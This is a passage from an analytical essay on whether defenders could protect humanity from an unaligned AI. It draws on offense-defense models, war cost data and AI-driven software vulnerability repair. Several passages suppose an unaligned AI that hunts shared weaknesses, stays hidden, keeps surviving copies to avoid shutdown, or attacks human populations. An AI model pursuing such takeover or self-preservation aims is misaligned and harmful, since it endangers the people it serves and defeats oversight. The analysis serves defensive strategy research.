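Missile defense is the paper's example of a case where saturation probably fails. A ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, dividing them evenly. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

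E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If both sides double their missiles, the ratio D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. To saturate the defense, the ship would have to fill the air with so many interceptors that nothing could get past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would interfere with one another.

The defender can still limit hits by firing more interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor works 80% of the time and every surviving missile hits, keeping expected hits to one against A missiles takes ln A / ln 5 interceptors per missile. That is about 2.9 against 100 missiles, 4.3 against 1,000 and 8.6 against a million, so increasing the attack 10,000-fold from 100 missiles only triples the interceptors needed per missile. This ratio has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that the increase might never matter to a defender with 99 times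 the attacker's resources.

This can fail for two reasons. The first is that interceptors may cost much more than missiles. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, using 8.6 interceptors per missile means a defense ratio of 86, close to the limit of 99 for a side with 99% of resources. If one hit would be fatal and the defender wants expected hits of only 0.01, it needs about 11.4 interceptors per missile, which raises the ratio to 114, above that limit.

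The other problem is that failures may not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the attacker has a decoy that fools every interceptor. Then 1,000 missiles produce at least ten expected hits no matter how many interceptors the ship fires, because they would all fail together. Adding a different kind of defense would help.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cybersecurity: small increases in the number or quality of defenses can offset exponential increases in the number of independent attacks. If each layer of defense stops 90% of attacks independently of the others, one more layer cancels a tenfold increase in attacks. The paper also observes that attacks are often less independent than they look, because a system that withstands one attempt with a given technique will typically withstand a million repetitions.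 Correlation therefore helps the defender when attacks resemble one another, and the attacker when defenses share a weakness. An unaligned AI with few resources would presumably look for a shared weakness instead of making a million attempts.

Drone swarms may favor the defender more than missiles do. Defensive drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

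### Plugging holes and watching them

In the software model, a defender who finds a hole closes it for good. Often, though, a defender can only keep watch over a hole, and then better searching can help the attacker instead. For example, suppose a fortress has 1,000 weak points and 50 guards. If both sides know of 40 weak points, the guards can cover them all. If better tools reveal 500 to both sides, 450 are unguarded. If the defender could brick up each weak point it found, the same tools would help it, because it would eventually run out of weak points to fix.

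A vaccine comes close to plugging a hole, at least for one pathogen. Monitoring hospitals for unusual illnesses is a form of watching, and it takes up the time of a limited number of doctors and laboratories. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that even in computing a repair can be difficult, impossible or undesirable, as when fixing a hardware flaw would slow the machine. The human body is an extreme case, because nobody can redesign it at short notice. The paper also suggests that AI could shift the balance back toward defenders by writing provably secure software.

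Inspection has a similar split. Better AI helps inspectors when they can measure what they care about, such as poison in drinking water. But it may help the forger when inspectors have to judge by appearances, such as whether an order for laboratory supplies looks legitimate. The forger can keep revising the order until a copy of the inspector's software accepts it.

Watching for attacks has an advantage because a failed attack can give the attacker away. Lohn and Jackson (2022) show this in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* with a model of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into an organization's computers. In their baseline, each message has a 3% chance of fooling its reader and about a 2.5% chance of setting off an alarm. The attacker's chance of getting in unnoticed peaks at 28% with 26 messages, then falls because further messages mostly add to the risk of discovery.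 If AI writes far more convincing messages, the peak rises to 84% with nine messages. A much better automated detector brings it back down to 28%, with two messages. An unaligned AI that had to stay hidden would face the same limit on how many times it could try, so it can be misleading to say that "the attacker only has to succeed once."

### When new flaws keep appearing

Lohn and Jackson also examine whether searchers ever run out of flaws. In their model, the rate of discovery falls with searching time t as C × t^(−α), where C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly it falls. If α is above 1, as it is for simple automated tools that feed a program random inputs, the total number of finds approaches a ceiling, so a defender can come close to saturation. If α is below 1, as it is for crowds of human bug hunters, the total keeps growing. In their projections, the simple tools stop finding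 anything after a few months, while the humans and two imagined AI systems are still finding flaws after ten years.

They acknowledge that no program contains infinitely many flaws, but the limit may be too distant to matter. They even suggest that more creative searching could be counterproductive, since it would keep revealing flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit. The equivalent question for pathogens is whether an AI that designs them runs out of new ways to harm people or keeps finding more.

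*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that finding flaws faster can make repair the bottleneck. If flaws are found faster than defenders can fix them, the backlog grows and systems stay exposed for longer.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model open flaws as a queue in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. New flaws join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender repairs it or an attacker exploits it. In one example, five flaws arrive in each unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and repairs all four times as fast, the number of open flaws at any moment doesn't change, but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time, which is still about 41% of the flaws. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, exploits rise to 13.23 per unit of time, or about 66% of the flaws.

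Equal acceleration is therefore bad for a population that can survive only a limited number of successful attacks, because it would reach that number in a quarter of the time. The same model shows that spare repair capacity greatly reduces losses. In another example, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. A defender with just enough capacity to repair 100 loses 6.79 of them to attackers, and doubling that capacity reduces the loss to 0.29.

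*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who attract others to the flaw they are working on. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the spare repair rate, which is the repair rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. The baseline meets both conditions, with attacker growth at 0.15, discovery at 0.25 and spare repair at 0.20, but a flaw is still exploited 34 times on average.

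They then double the abilities of both sides. Repair, at 1.20, is now much faster than attacker growth, at 0.55, but discovery, at 0.50, is slower, so the expected number of exploits is infinite. A few flaws cause this by going undiscovered for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing.

The result depends on what AI speeds up. The attackers' growth rate more than doubles because the model doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave. In a variant where interest in a flaw fades over time, the total stays finite. More generally, the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery and repair, limits the defense. With a fixed budget, the defender does best to keep discovery and spare repair capacity equal.

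Infections multiply too, so the mathematics roughly fits the early spread of an epidemic, before many people are immune. Doctors have to notice the disease, and somebody has to make and distribute a treatment. An aligned AI's ability to design a vaccine in a day doesn't help much if the disease spreads unnoticed for two months.

### Protecting many targets at once

A population is a large number of separate targets, and Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models what that does to a defender. His "arms race ratio" compares how much an extra unit of attack raises the chance of a breach with how much an extra unit of defense lowers it. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. If the defender has a fixed capacity for processing warnings and divides it evenly among N systems, the ratio at the start of the race is

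R₀ = αN / (δs(1 + γ(N − 1))).

Here α is the potency of the attacker's AI, δ is the effectiveness of the defender's, and s is the defender's total capacity for processing warnings. γ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning from one system helps protect the others. At γ = 1, the number of systems, N, cancels out, so the defender is no worse off with a million systems than with one. At γ = 0, the ratio grows in proportion to N, so defense becomes useless as the number of systems rises.

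Suppose the ratio for one system is 0.1, which strongly favors the defender. With 100 systems, the ratio rises to 10 if the defender shares no information between them and stays at 0.1 with complete sharing. If γ is only 0.1, the ratio is about 0.92, so even modest sharing keeps the defender slightly ahead.

Spending on human protection can be divided in a similar way. The defender pays a *shared cost* once for everyone, such as the cost of designing a vaccine, and a *per-person cost* again for each person or building, such as the cost of a mask or an air filter. Sharing information makes more of the burden a shared cost, but it can't do this for masks, because each person still needs to be given one.

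Even with complete sharing, the total risk still grows, because small risks add up across many systems as they do across repeated attacks. Bono also models attackers who adapt to the defenses they meet. The more a defender invests, the more an attacker gains by learning to defeat that investment, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as its investment grows. In the simpler models, an attacker can't undo coverage that the defender already has.

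The defender's own use of AI may also increase the number of targets. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that creates more openings for attack as it deploys AI more widely. The firm can keep up by scaling its defenses if the openings grow in proportion to deployment, but if they grow faster, even the best choice of defenses no longer makes up the difference. An aligned side that put AI in charge of its farms, power plants and waterworks might be in this position. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than comprehensive defense, and that the gap widens as weaknesses multiply. They offer no model to support this, and it applies less to a single aligned AI that can coordinate its own copies than to thousands of companies and governments.

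### Whether defenders keep up

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) criticizes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result on the grounds that saturation helps only defenders who invest in defense, and that an attacker who invests anything will beat a company that invests nothing. Scaling arguments assume that both sides' spending rises together, which may not happen in peacetime.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* is more optimistic. It compares fears of a hugely lopsided balance to old forecasts that the world would run out of oil and collapse, which underestimated how much people would adjust. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who imagines AI-designed weapons attacking a world that has otherwise stayed the same. But people adjusted to expensive oil over years, guided by prices, whereas a surprise attack might leave no time to adjust.

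A side with most of the world's computing power has some reason to expect a head start. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as training gets cheaper, those who spend most on computing discover new abilities first and can use them to build defenses before others catch up. They make an exception for fields such as biotechnology, which may favor the attacker so heavily that even superior models can't provide a defense. They also note that a leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Killing people could be such a task, because human bodies are not getting harder to kill. An attacker may need only a certain level of skill, beyond which the size of the leader's advantage makes little difference.

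Defenders' spending is also a poor guide to their safety. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. When defense has a strong advantage, keeping the peace takes little spending. The worst case is an intermediate offensive advantage, where deterrence takes heavy spending and wars are long and destructive. When offense has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. A quick war would still be disastrous if it killed everyone, but the pattern suggests that protecting people would burden the aligned side most when defense was difficult but still worth attempting.

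### Whether protection for people can reach saturation

Gap exploitation, one of the four conditions, clearly holds for humans today, because most people breathe unfiltered air and eat food grown in open fields. The other three determine whether more investment would eventually favor the defender.

Whether saturation looks feasible depends on how one counts the routes of attack. If each possible pathogen is a route, nobody knows how many there are, and a creative AI might keep designing new ones just as Lohn and Jackson's bug hunters keep finding flaws. A defender who relied on a separate vaccine for each might never catch up. But every pathogen or poison has to enter the body through the airways, mouth, eyes, or skin, including through bites and wounds. General countermeasures such as air filters can protect these few entrances even against new designs. Eight billion people still have an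 enormous number of entrances to protect, but the number doesn't grow when the attacker spends more. In this respect bodies are easier to defend than software, because programmers add new flaws with every update.

Local defense superiority is more doubtful, because barriers leak. If a filter lets through 0.1% of particles, an attacker can offset the filter by releasing 1,000 times as many. The invasion model's limit on crowding rules this out, but there may be no such limit on how much of an agent an attacker can release into the air. A contagious pathogen doesn't need a large release, because it reproduces. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives this as a reason to think attackers have the advantage in biology, since the damage multiplies before anyone can respond.

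However, contagion also means that an imperfect barrier can stop an outbreak if nearly everyone uses it. Suppose each infected person would normally infect ten others. If masks and filters block 95% of transmission, each infects only half a person on average, and every initial infection leads to about two cases in total before the outbreak dies out. If they block 85%, each infects 1.5 people and the outbreak keeps growing. The barrier offers less protection if the attacker releases the agent everywhere at once, since the attack then doesn't depend on spread from person to person.

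Whether a defense succeeds overall depends on how many deaths count as defeat. If protection cuts each person's risk of death to one in a million, about 8,000 of eight billion people would still die. Those deaths would barely affect humanity's chance of survival, but a defender who wants to save everyone would have failed.

Air, water and food also differ in how long people can go without them. People survive only minutes without air, so its protection has to work all the time. Water is easier to protect, since people can store it, test it and purify it at the tap. Food is the hardest to protect at its source, because farmers grow most crops outdoors over huge areas. But stored food protects people for as long as it lasts against any attack on farming, whether the attacker spreads a crop disease or destroys fertilizer plants, so it gives the defender time without requiring it to predict the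 attack.

The remaining difficulty is that technology may keep adding ways to attack people. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that technology can change the balance between attack and defense by creating a new form of conflict, changing how an existing one works, or increasing how much each side invests. Saturation helps when investment increases, but not when a new form of conflict appears. Excellent air filters, for example, don't protect the people in a building from a drone that breaks the window.

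If attackers invent ten new routes a year and defenders take six months to close each one, five are open at any time. If AI makes both ten times as fast, five are still open, each for about 18 days. But closing a route may speed up less, because somebody has to manufacture and install the protection. If invention becomes ten times as fast and closing only twice as fast, 25 are open. Defenders may also learn of a new route only when an attacker uses it. The Course Correct observes that engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, and that this doesn't really work when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

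## What the history of war shows about the cost of protecting populations

The formal models describe how a defense ratio might rise or fall as both sides spend more, but they don't give its value for any real conflict. Wars provide some measurements, although hardly any of the attackers wanted to kill everyone, which matters a lot for some of the evidence and very little for the rest.

### What countries have spent

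World military spending came to $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The United States spent 3.1% of its output, China an estimated 1.7% and Russia 7.5%. Ukraine spent about 40%, up from 3.7% in 2016. Shares that high were normal for great powers in the Second World War. Economic historians usually estimate that the United States put about 40% of its output into the war at the peak, and that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union each put in more than half.

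A society can evidently carry a military burden of 40% or 50% for a few years. But these figures are only a loose guide to the defensive burden, because military budgets also pay for attack and little of the money shields civilians directly. The highest burdens on record also come from countries that managed to keep fighting, which leaves out defenders who lost quickly. France, for example, stopped paying for its defense in 1940 because Germany had beaten it.

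SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's economy is about twelve times the size of Ukraine's and that Russia spends a little over twice as much on its military. Ukraine has still held most of its territory, with help from foreign aid that SIPRI counts in the donors' budgets, not Ukraine's. An aligned side with 99% of the world's resources would start in a far better position. If it could protect people with as few resources, relative to its enemy's, as Ukraine has needed to hold ground, the burden would be trivial. But holding a front doesn't keep everyone behind it alive, because drones and missiles fly over it and hit cities.

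### The price of stopping a drone

Since 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine with large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly into a target and explode. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimate in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* that each costs about $35,000. Fewer than one in ten reached its target between September 2022 and December 2024, so Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it hit. That was still a third of what it paid per target hit with its most cost-effective missile.

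The price Ukraine pays to stop a Shahed depends on the weapon it uses. The Patriot price below is a CSIS estimate that Small Wars Journal reported, and the prices of the two air-to-air missiles come from *Last Rounds?*, a CSIS study of American missile stocks. The price of the Sting, a small Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones, comes from the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026).

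| Weapon fired at the drone | Price | Price divided by the drone's price |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3.9 million | 111 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 13 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |

A defender that had only Patriots would spend $111 to stop each dollar of attack even if every shot hit, which is more than a side with 99% of the world's resources could afford. With Stings, it would spend seven cents. These figures cover only the price of one shot, and Delo.ua points out that the full cost of a successful interception includes misses, radars and round-the-clock crews. Even if these multiplied the cost by ten, defending with Stings would still be cheaper than attacking.

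The ratio fell that far because Ukraine had time to invent cheaper interceptor drones and build them in quantity. It began buying them on a large scale in 2025, three years into the war, and by December its Defense Ministry was reporting deliveries of nearly 950 a day.

Russia then changed the drone. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that Russia replaced the piston engine with a jet because Ukraine's interceptors had made the older model ineffective. The first jet version flew about twice as fast, and the new models probably cost several times as much. In October 2026, by the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of the jets. By the last week of November it was stopping 77% of the jets, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*,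 which still left 255 that it failed to stop in a single week. (The General Staff has an obvious interest in reporting success.)

Interceptors fast enough to catch the jets cost more too. Delo.ua reports that one model costs under $10,000 and that two small missiles in development will cost at most $20,000 each. Those limits are four to eight times the price of a Sting. The price of the attack has also risen several times over, so the cost ratio may hardly have changed. But in October, the share of drones that got through was about three times as high for jets as for the older type. A defender can be ahead on cost while more of its people die, and each change of weapon gives the attacker some months before the defense catches up.

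### When money is not the limit

Cheap interceptors don't work against ballistic missiles, and CSIS sees no good substitute for the Patriot and two other expensive systems for stopping them. In the 39 days of fighting between the United States and Iran before the 2026 ceasefire, American forces fired an estimated 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots from a stock of about 2,330. At $3.9 million each, they cost between $4 billion and $6 billion, or around half a percent of a year's American military spending.

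The money was easy to find, but the missiles are hard to replace. The manufacturer makes about 600 a year, roughly half of them for allies, and CSIS expects rebuilding the stock to take about three and a half years. In late July, Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges* (2026) reported that fewer than 1,000 were left. Measuring the defense ratio in dollars assumes that the defender can turn money into protection before the next attack. In a short war, the defender has to rely on what it already has, so an attacker that can choose when to strike has an advantage that the ratio doesn't capture.

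CSIS still judged that the United States had enough missiles to continue that war, mainly because Iran was firing far fewer. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, drone launches were down by 83% and missile launches by 90%. This decline was probably due in large part to American strikes, which hit more than 13,000 targets over the whole campaign. The aligned side could relieve its own defenses this way only if it knew where its opponent was.

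Some analysts think the price of an interceptor should be compared with the value of what it protects, rather than with the price of the weapon it destroys. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* discusses a popular example from the Red Sea, where the US Navy fired $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Each missile cost 1,000 times as much as a drone, but the missiles were protecting warships worth about $2 billion and a route that carried a tenth of the world's seaborne trade. This is a good argument that the interceptions were worth the money, but it doesn't show that a defender can keep paying for them. The same article acknowledges that the United States could not go on intercepting Houthi attacks indefinitely, and describes air defense as a way to gain time to end the threat by other means.

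The same distinction applies to human lives. An aligned AI might value the people it serves above everything else it protects, and so accept any ratio, but it would still run out of resources if the ratio stayed too high for long enough.

### The Cold War test

*Damage Limiting*, a 1964 study by the Pentagon's research office, estimated the cost of protecting the entire American population from a Soviet attack. It assumed a population of 210 million and an attack on military bases combined with 400 missiles aimed at cities. With no new shelters, about 30% of Americans would survive. Spending $70 million on 70 million places in fallout shelters would raise that to 38%, and spending $5.8 billion on places for everyone would raise it to 52%. Adding blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas would bring the total cost to $16.2 billion and survival to 58%. Extending them to the 100 largest areas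 would cost another $6.2 billion and save only 2% more.

The first of those steps costs about $4 per additional survivor in the dollars of the time, and the last about $1,500. The planners concluded that after the fallout shelters, money would do more good if spent on missile defense, which also protected industry, and on missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles before launch.

They then compared what the United States would have to spend on all these measures with what the Soviet Union spent on the attack. The answer depended on how many survivors the United States wanted. It also depended on whether the Soviet Union bunched its missiles three to a site, where they were easier to destroy, or spread them out. These are the ratios of total American to total Soviet spending, for a Soviet outlay of $15 billion:

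| Americans surviving | Three Soviet missiles per site | One Soviet missile per site |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 62% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 69% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Glenn Kent, the Air Force general who led a fuller study later that year, describes the outcome in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). After his team corrected for the real cost of Soviet weapons, the ratio was about 2 to 1 for keeping 70% of Americans alive and probably 6 to 1 for 90%. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said the United States probably would not win such a race. He also foresaw that critics would point to the 60 million dead that a 70% survival rate implied. He wanted to negotiate a treaty limiting the defenses instead of building them, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972.

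The idea returned as a formal test in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed a large new system of missile defenses. In a February 1985 speech, his adviser Paul Nitze said that the United States would deploy such defenses only if they were feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin". Arms Control Wonk (2010) explains that the last condition required an additional unit of defense to cost less than an additional unit of offense. The defense ratio for the next missile therefore had to be below 1. If it was above 1, the Soviet Union could cancel any new defense for less than the United States had spent on it.

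Supporters of Reagan's plan replied that the ratio could change. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that costs change as technology does. Ukraine's defense against the Shahed supports this, since the ratio fell by a factor of more than 1,500 once Ukraine could use Stings in place of Patriots. The ratio has been harder to lower for missiles. Four decades after Nitze's speech, CSIS found that American defensive missiles cost roughly twice as much as offensive ones, because hitting a missile in flight takes more speed and better guidance than hitting a building.

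Nitze's threshold of 1 suits rivals with similar resources. Against an attacker with a hundredth of its resources, a defender facing Kent's ratio of 6 would have to commit only about 6% of what it owned. The ratio's growth is more worrying, because between Kent's two figures, cutting deaths to a third tripled the ratio. Two figures are far too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern continued, a defender with 99% of the world's resources could not reduce deaths below about 0.6%, or nearly 50 million people in a population of eight billion.

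### Deterring an opponent that has no cities

Because defense was so expensive, the nuclear powers came to rely on the threat of retaliation. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* sums up this doctrine as the belief that offense is good and defense is bad. Each side had to be confident that it could absorb a first strike and still hit back, so that neither had a reason to go first. A missile defense over one side's cities would weaken the other's confidence and push it to build more missiles. In a 1985 note reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a senior American official recorded that Soviet negotiators were making this argument about Reagan's missile defense plan.

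Retaliation was also much cheaper than protection. A country that could still destroy its opponent's cities after being attacked didn't need to match every new missile its opponent built.

An unaligned AI has no cities, but the aligned side could threaten its data centers and power supplies. That threat works only if the AI would keep something by holding back, and an AI that expects its makers to shut it down would not. Losing a data center is also quite different from losing a city, because the AI may regard the loss as temporary if a single copy of it survives somewhere with the means to rebuild.

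An aligned AI would have one advantage over nuclear planners, who worried constantly about whether their missiles would survive a first strike. A plague that killed every human would leave the AI's machines intact and able to retaliate. To deter the attack, though, the AI would still have to convince the attacker that it would retaliate after everyone it served was dead. Governments had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, since destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back their own.

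The bargain McNamara wanted is harder to apply to a conflict with an AI. Under the 1972 treaty, each side deliberately left most of its people exposed in return for the other side doing the same. Humans who gave up their masks and shelters would get nothing comparable from an AI with no people to expose. So even where the arithmetic looks as bad as it did in 1964, the aligned side has less reason to give up on protection than the nuclear powers had.

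### Whether technology changes the balance

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people overestimate the effect of new weapons. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from horses and swords to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok finds similar stability elsewhere. Computing became about ten million times cheaper, yet hackers did not take over the world, and the cost of reading a genome fell about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. On this view, people who expect AI to be different need strong evidence.

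Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to defend what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore both helps and endangers everyone, and may leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, first objects that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offense and defense. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy but longer ones when defense is easy, and long wars can kill more people. The First World War, in which trenches gave defenders a strong advantage, was one of the deadliest in history. Death rates also depend on how many people a country is willing to lose before it surrenders, which may have little to do with its weapons. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries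 now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. By that measure, the balance has shifted greatly in favor of conquerors over the long run.

He also argues that looking for a trend is a mistake. If an invader wiped out a people during a brief period of offensive advantage, they gained nothing when the balance later returned to normal. Averages over six centuries offer little reassurance, because one large enough swing would be fatal. The record is also biased, since nobody would be around to compile it if an earlier swing had killed everyone.

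O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. The data contain no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide, but several per century since then. A commenter offered the less alarming explanation that wars used to be local and scattered in time, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but added little to the global death rate.

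O'Keefe's most relevant objection is to Tabarrok's explanation. Human attackers invent defenses as well because they need protection from their own weapons, but an AI might not need that protection. For example, if an AI made the atmosphere unbreathable, people would need sealed environments to survive, at enormous expense, while the AI would face little risk if it no longer needed human labor.

This exchange reflects a doubt about whether a single offense-defense balance exists. O'Keefe notes that scholars still dispute the theory after decades of work. Like The Course Correct, he treats the balance as specific to each pair of opponents, but measurements from real weapons suggest that it varies even within a pair. Ukraine and Russia had several different ratios within four years, and Pentagon planners calculated ratios from 0.5 to 4.3 for one pair of countries, depending on how many survivors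 they wanted and how the Soviet Union arranged its missiles.

### Attackers who wanted something left

Another commenter on O'Keefe's post argued that we can learn little here from wars between humans, because the victor nearly always wants somewhere habitable afterward. The means to make the planet unfit for civilization already exist, and the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use them. The commenter thought that humanity's treatment of rainforests, buffalo and rats might be a better guide. O'Keefe agreed that conflicts between species may be the better model in the extreme case, but still thought it useful to consider offense and defense, for instance when asking whether people could keep an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons. The comparison with animals also leaves out the aligned AI that could help defend humans.

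The commenter's point weakens some of the evidence much more than the rest. Death rates in war reflect restraint, surrender and the wish to rule over survivors, so they provide almost no evidence about an attacker to which none of these apply. The price of an interceptor, the share of drones that get through and the years it takes to refill a stockpile depend on engineering and factories, so they would be much the same whatever the attacker wanted.

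The 1964 calculations fall in between. They assumed an all-out attack, so the defender could not rely on restraint, but the imagined Soviet planners were aiming at factories, and people died because they lived nearby. An attacker that wanted to kill people would choose different targets and have no reason to stop. Fallout shelters save lives because the missiles eventually run out and the radiation fades, so people can come outside and grow food. They would have to stay inside if the attacker kept building weapons and still wanted to kill them.

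## Measurements from software security

An interceptor costs about the same whatever the attacker wants, and so does finding a flaw in a program. Software matters to human survival because power grids, water pumps and hospital equipment run on it. If the aligned side protects people with automated air filters, disease monitoring or defensive drones, those will run on software too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that cyberattacks are usually less directly disastrous than nuclear war or an engineered pathogen, but can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain.

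Software is also much easier to measure than war. Researchers can plant flaws in a program, run the same search on the same copy many times, and count what it finds and misses. Governments and AI companies did a lot of this in 2025 and 2026. (Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.)

### AI systems that find and repair flaws

The best-controlled results come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, each with a system that searched for flaws and wrote repairs without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs totaling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per repair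 on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%.

The organizers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could also count the failures. Together, the seven systems missed nine planted flaws and left another 11 unrepaired. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a search for software flaws, an attacker could still use those 20. The systems also found 18 unplanted flaws and repaired 11, but no one knows how many more the programs contain.

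DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. That figure covers any scored success, such as a useful bug report, so it understates the cost of a finished repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $359,000 as the total spent on computing and AI models in the final, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs of planted and real flaws. This total excludes the two years the teams spent building their systems, but the competition required the finalists to release those systems as open-source software, so anyone can now reuse them. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the same teams found 83 flaws in software that DARPA considered critically important, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

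The Firefox web browser shows what a well-staffed developer can do with such tools. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used one of them to search Firefox for two weeks and found 22 flaws. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth as many such flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then got access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better techniques for steering them and filtering out false alarms.

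### A backlog of repairs

Most software projects have a smaller staff than Mozilla. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May, it had reported about 530 severe flaws to these projects, and their maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

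The backlog was much larger by autumn. On November 2, the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its open-source work showed these totals:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of all the candidates. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

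Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders have questioned the company's numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found 202 repairs in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard listed 421.

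These are good reasons to discount the number of dangerous flaws, perhaps by half, but they don't eliminate the backlog. Between Garrity's count in September and the November update, the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of repairs on the dashboard by about 200. In the queueing models of Yun and colleagues, when a defender is in this position and attackers also speed up, the attackers exploit a growing share of the defender's flaws.

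Garrity found one sign that favors defenders. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so different searchers sometimes find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders.

The labor shortage is worst where one group finds the flaws and another has to fix them. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as the open-source maintainers had repaired by November. An aligned AI that could review and install its own repairs would presumably repair flaws even faster. But people would have to trust it to change the software that runs their hospitals and power stations, and their lack of that trust is part of the reason for the human review that now slows repairs.

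### Attacks arrive faster than repairs

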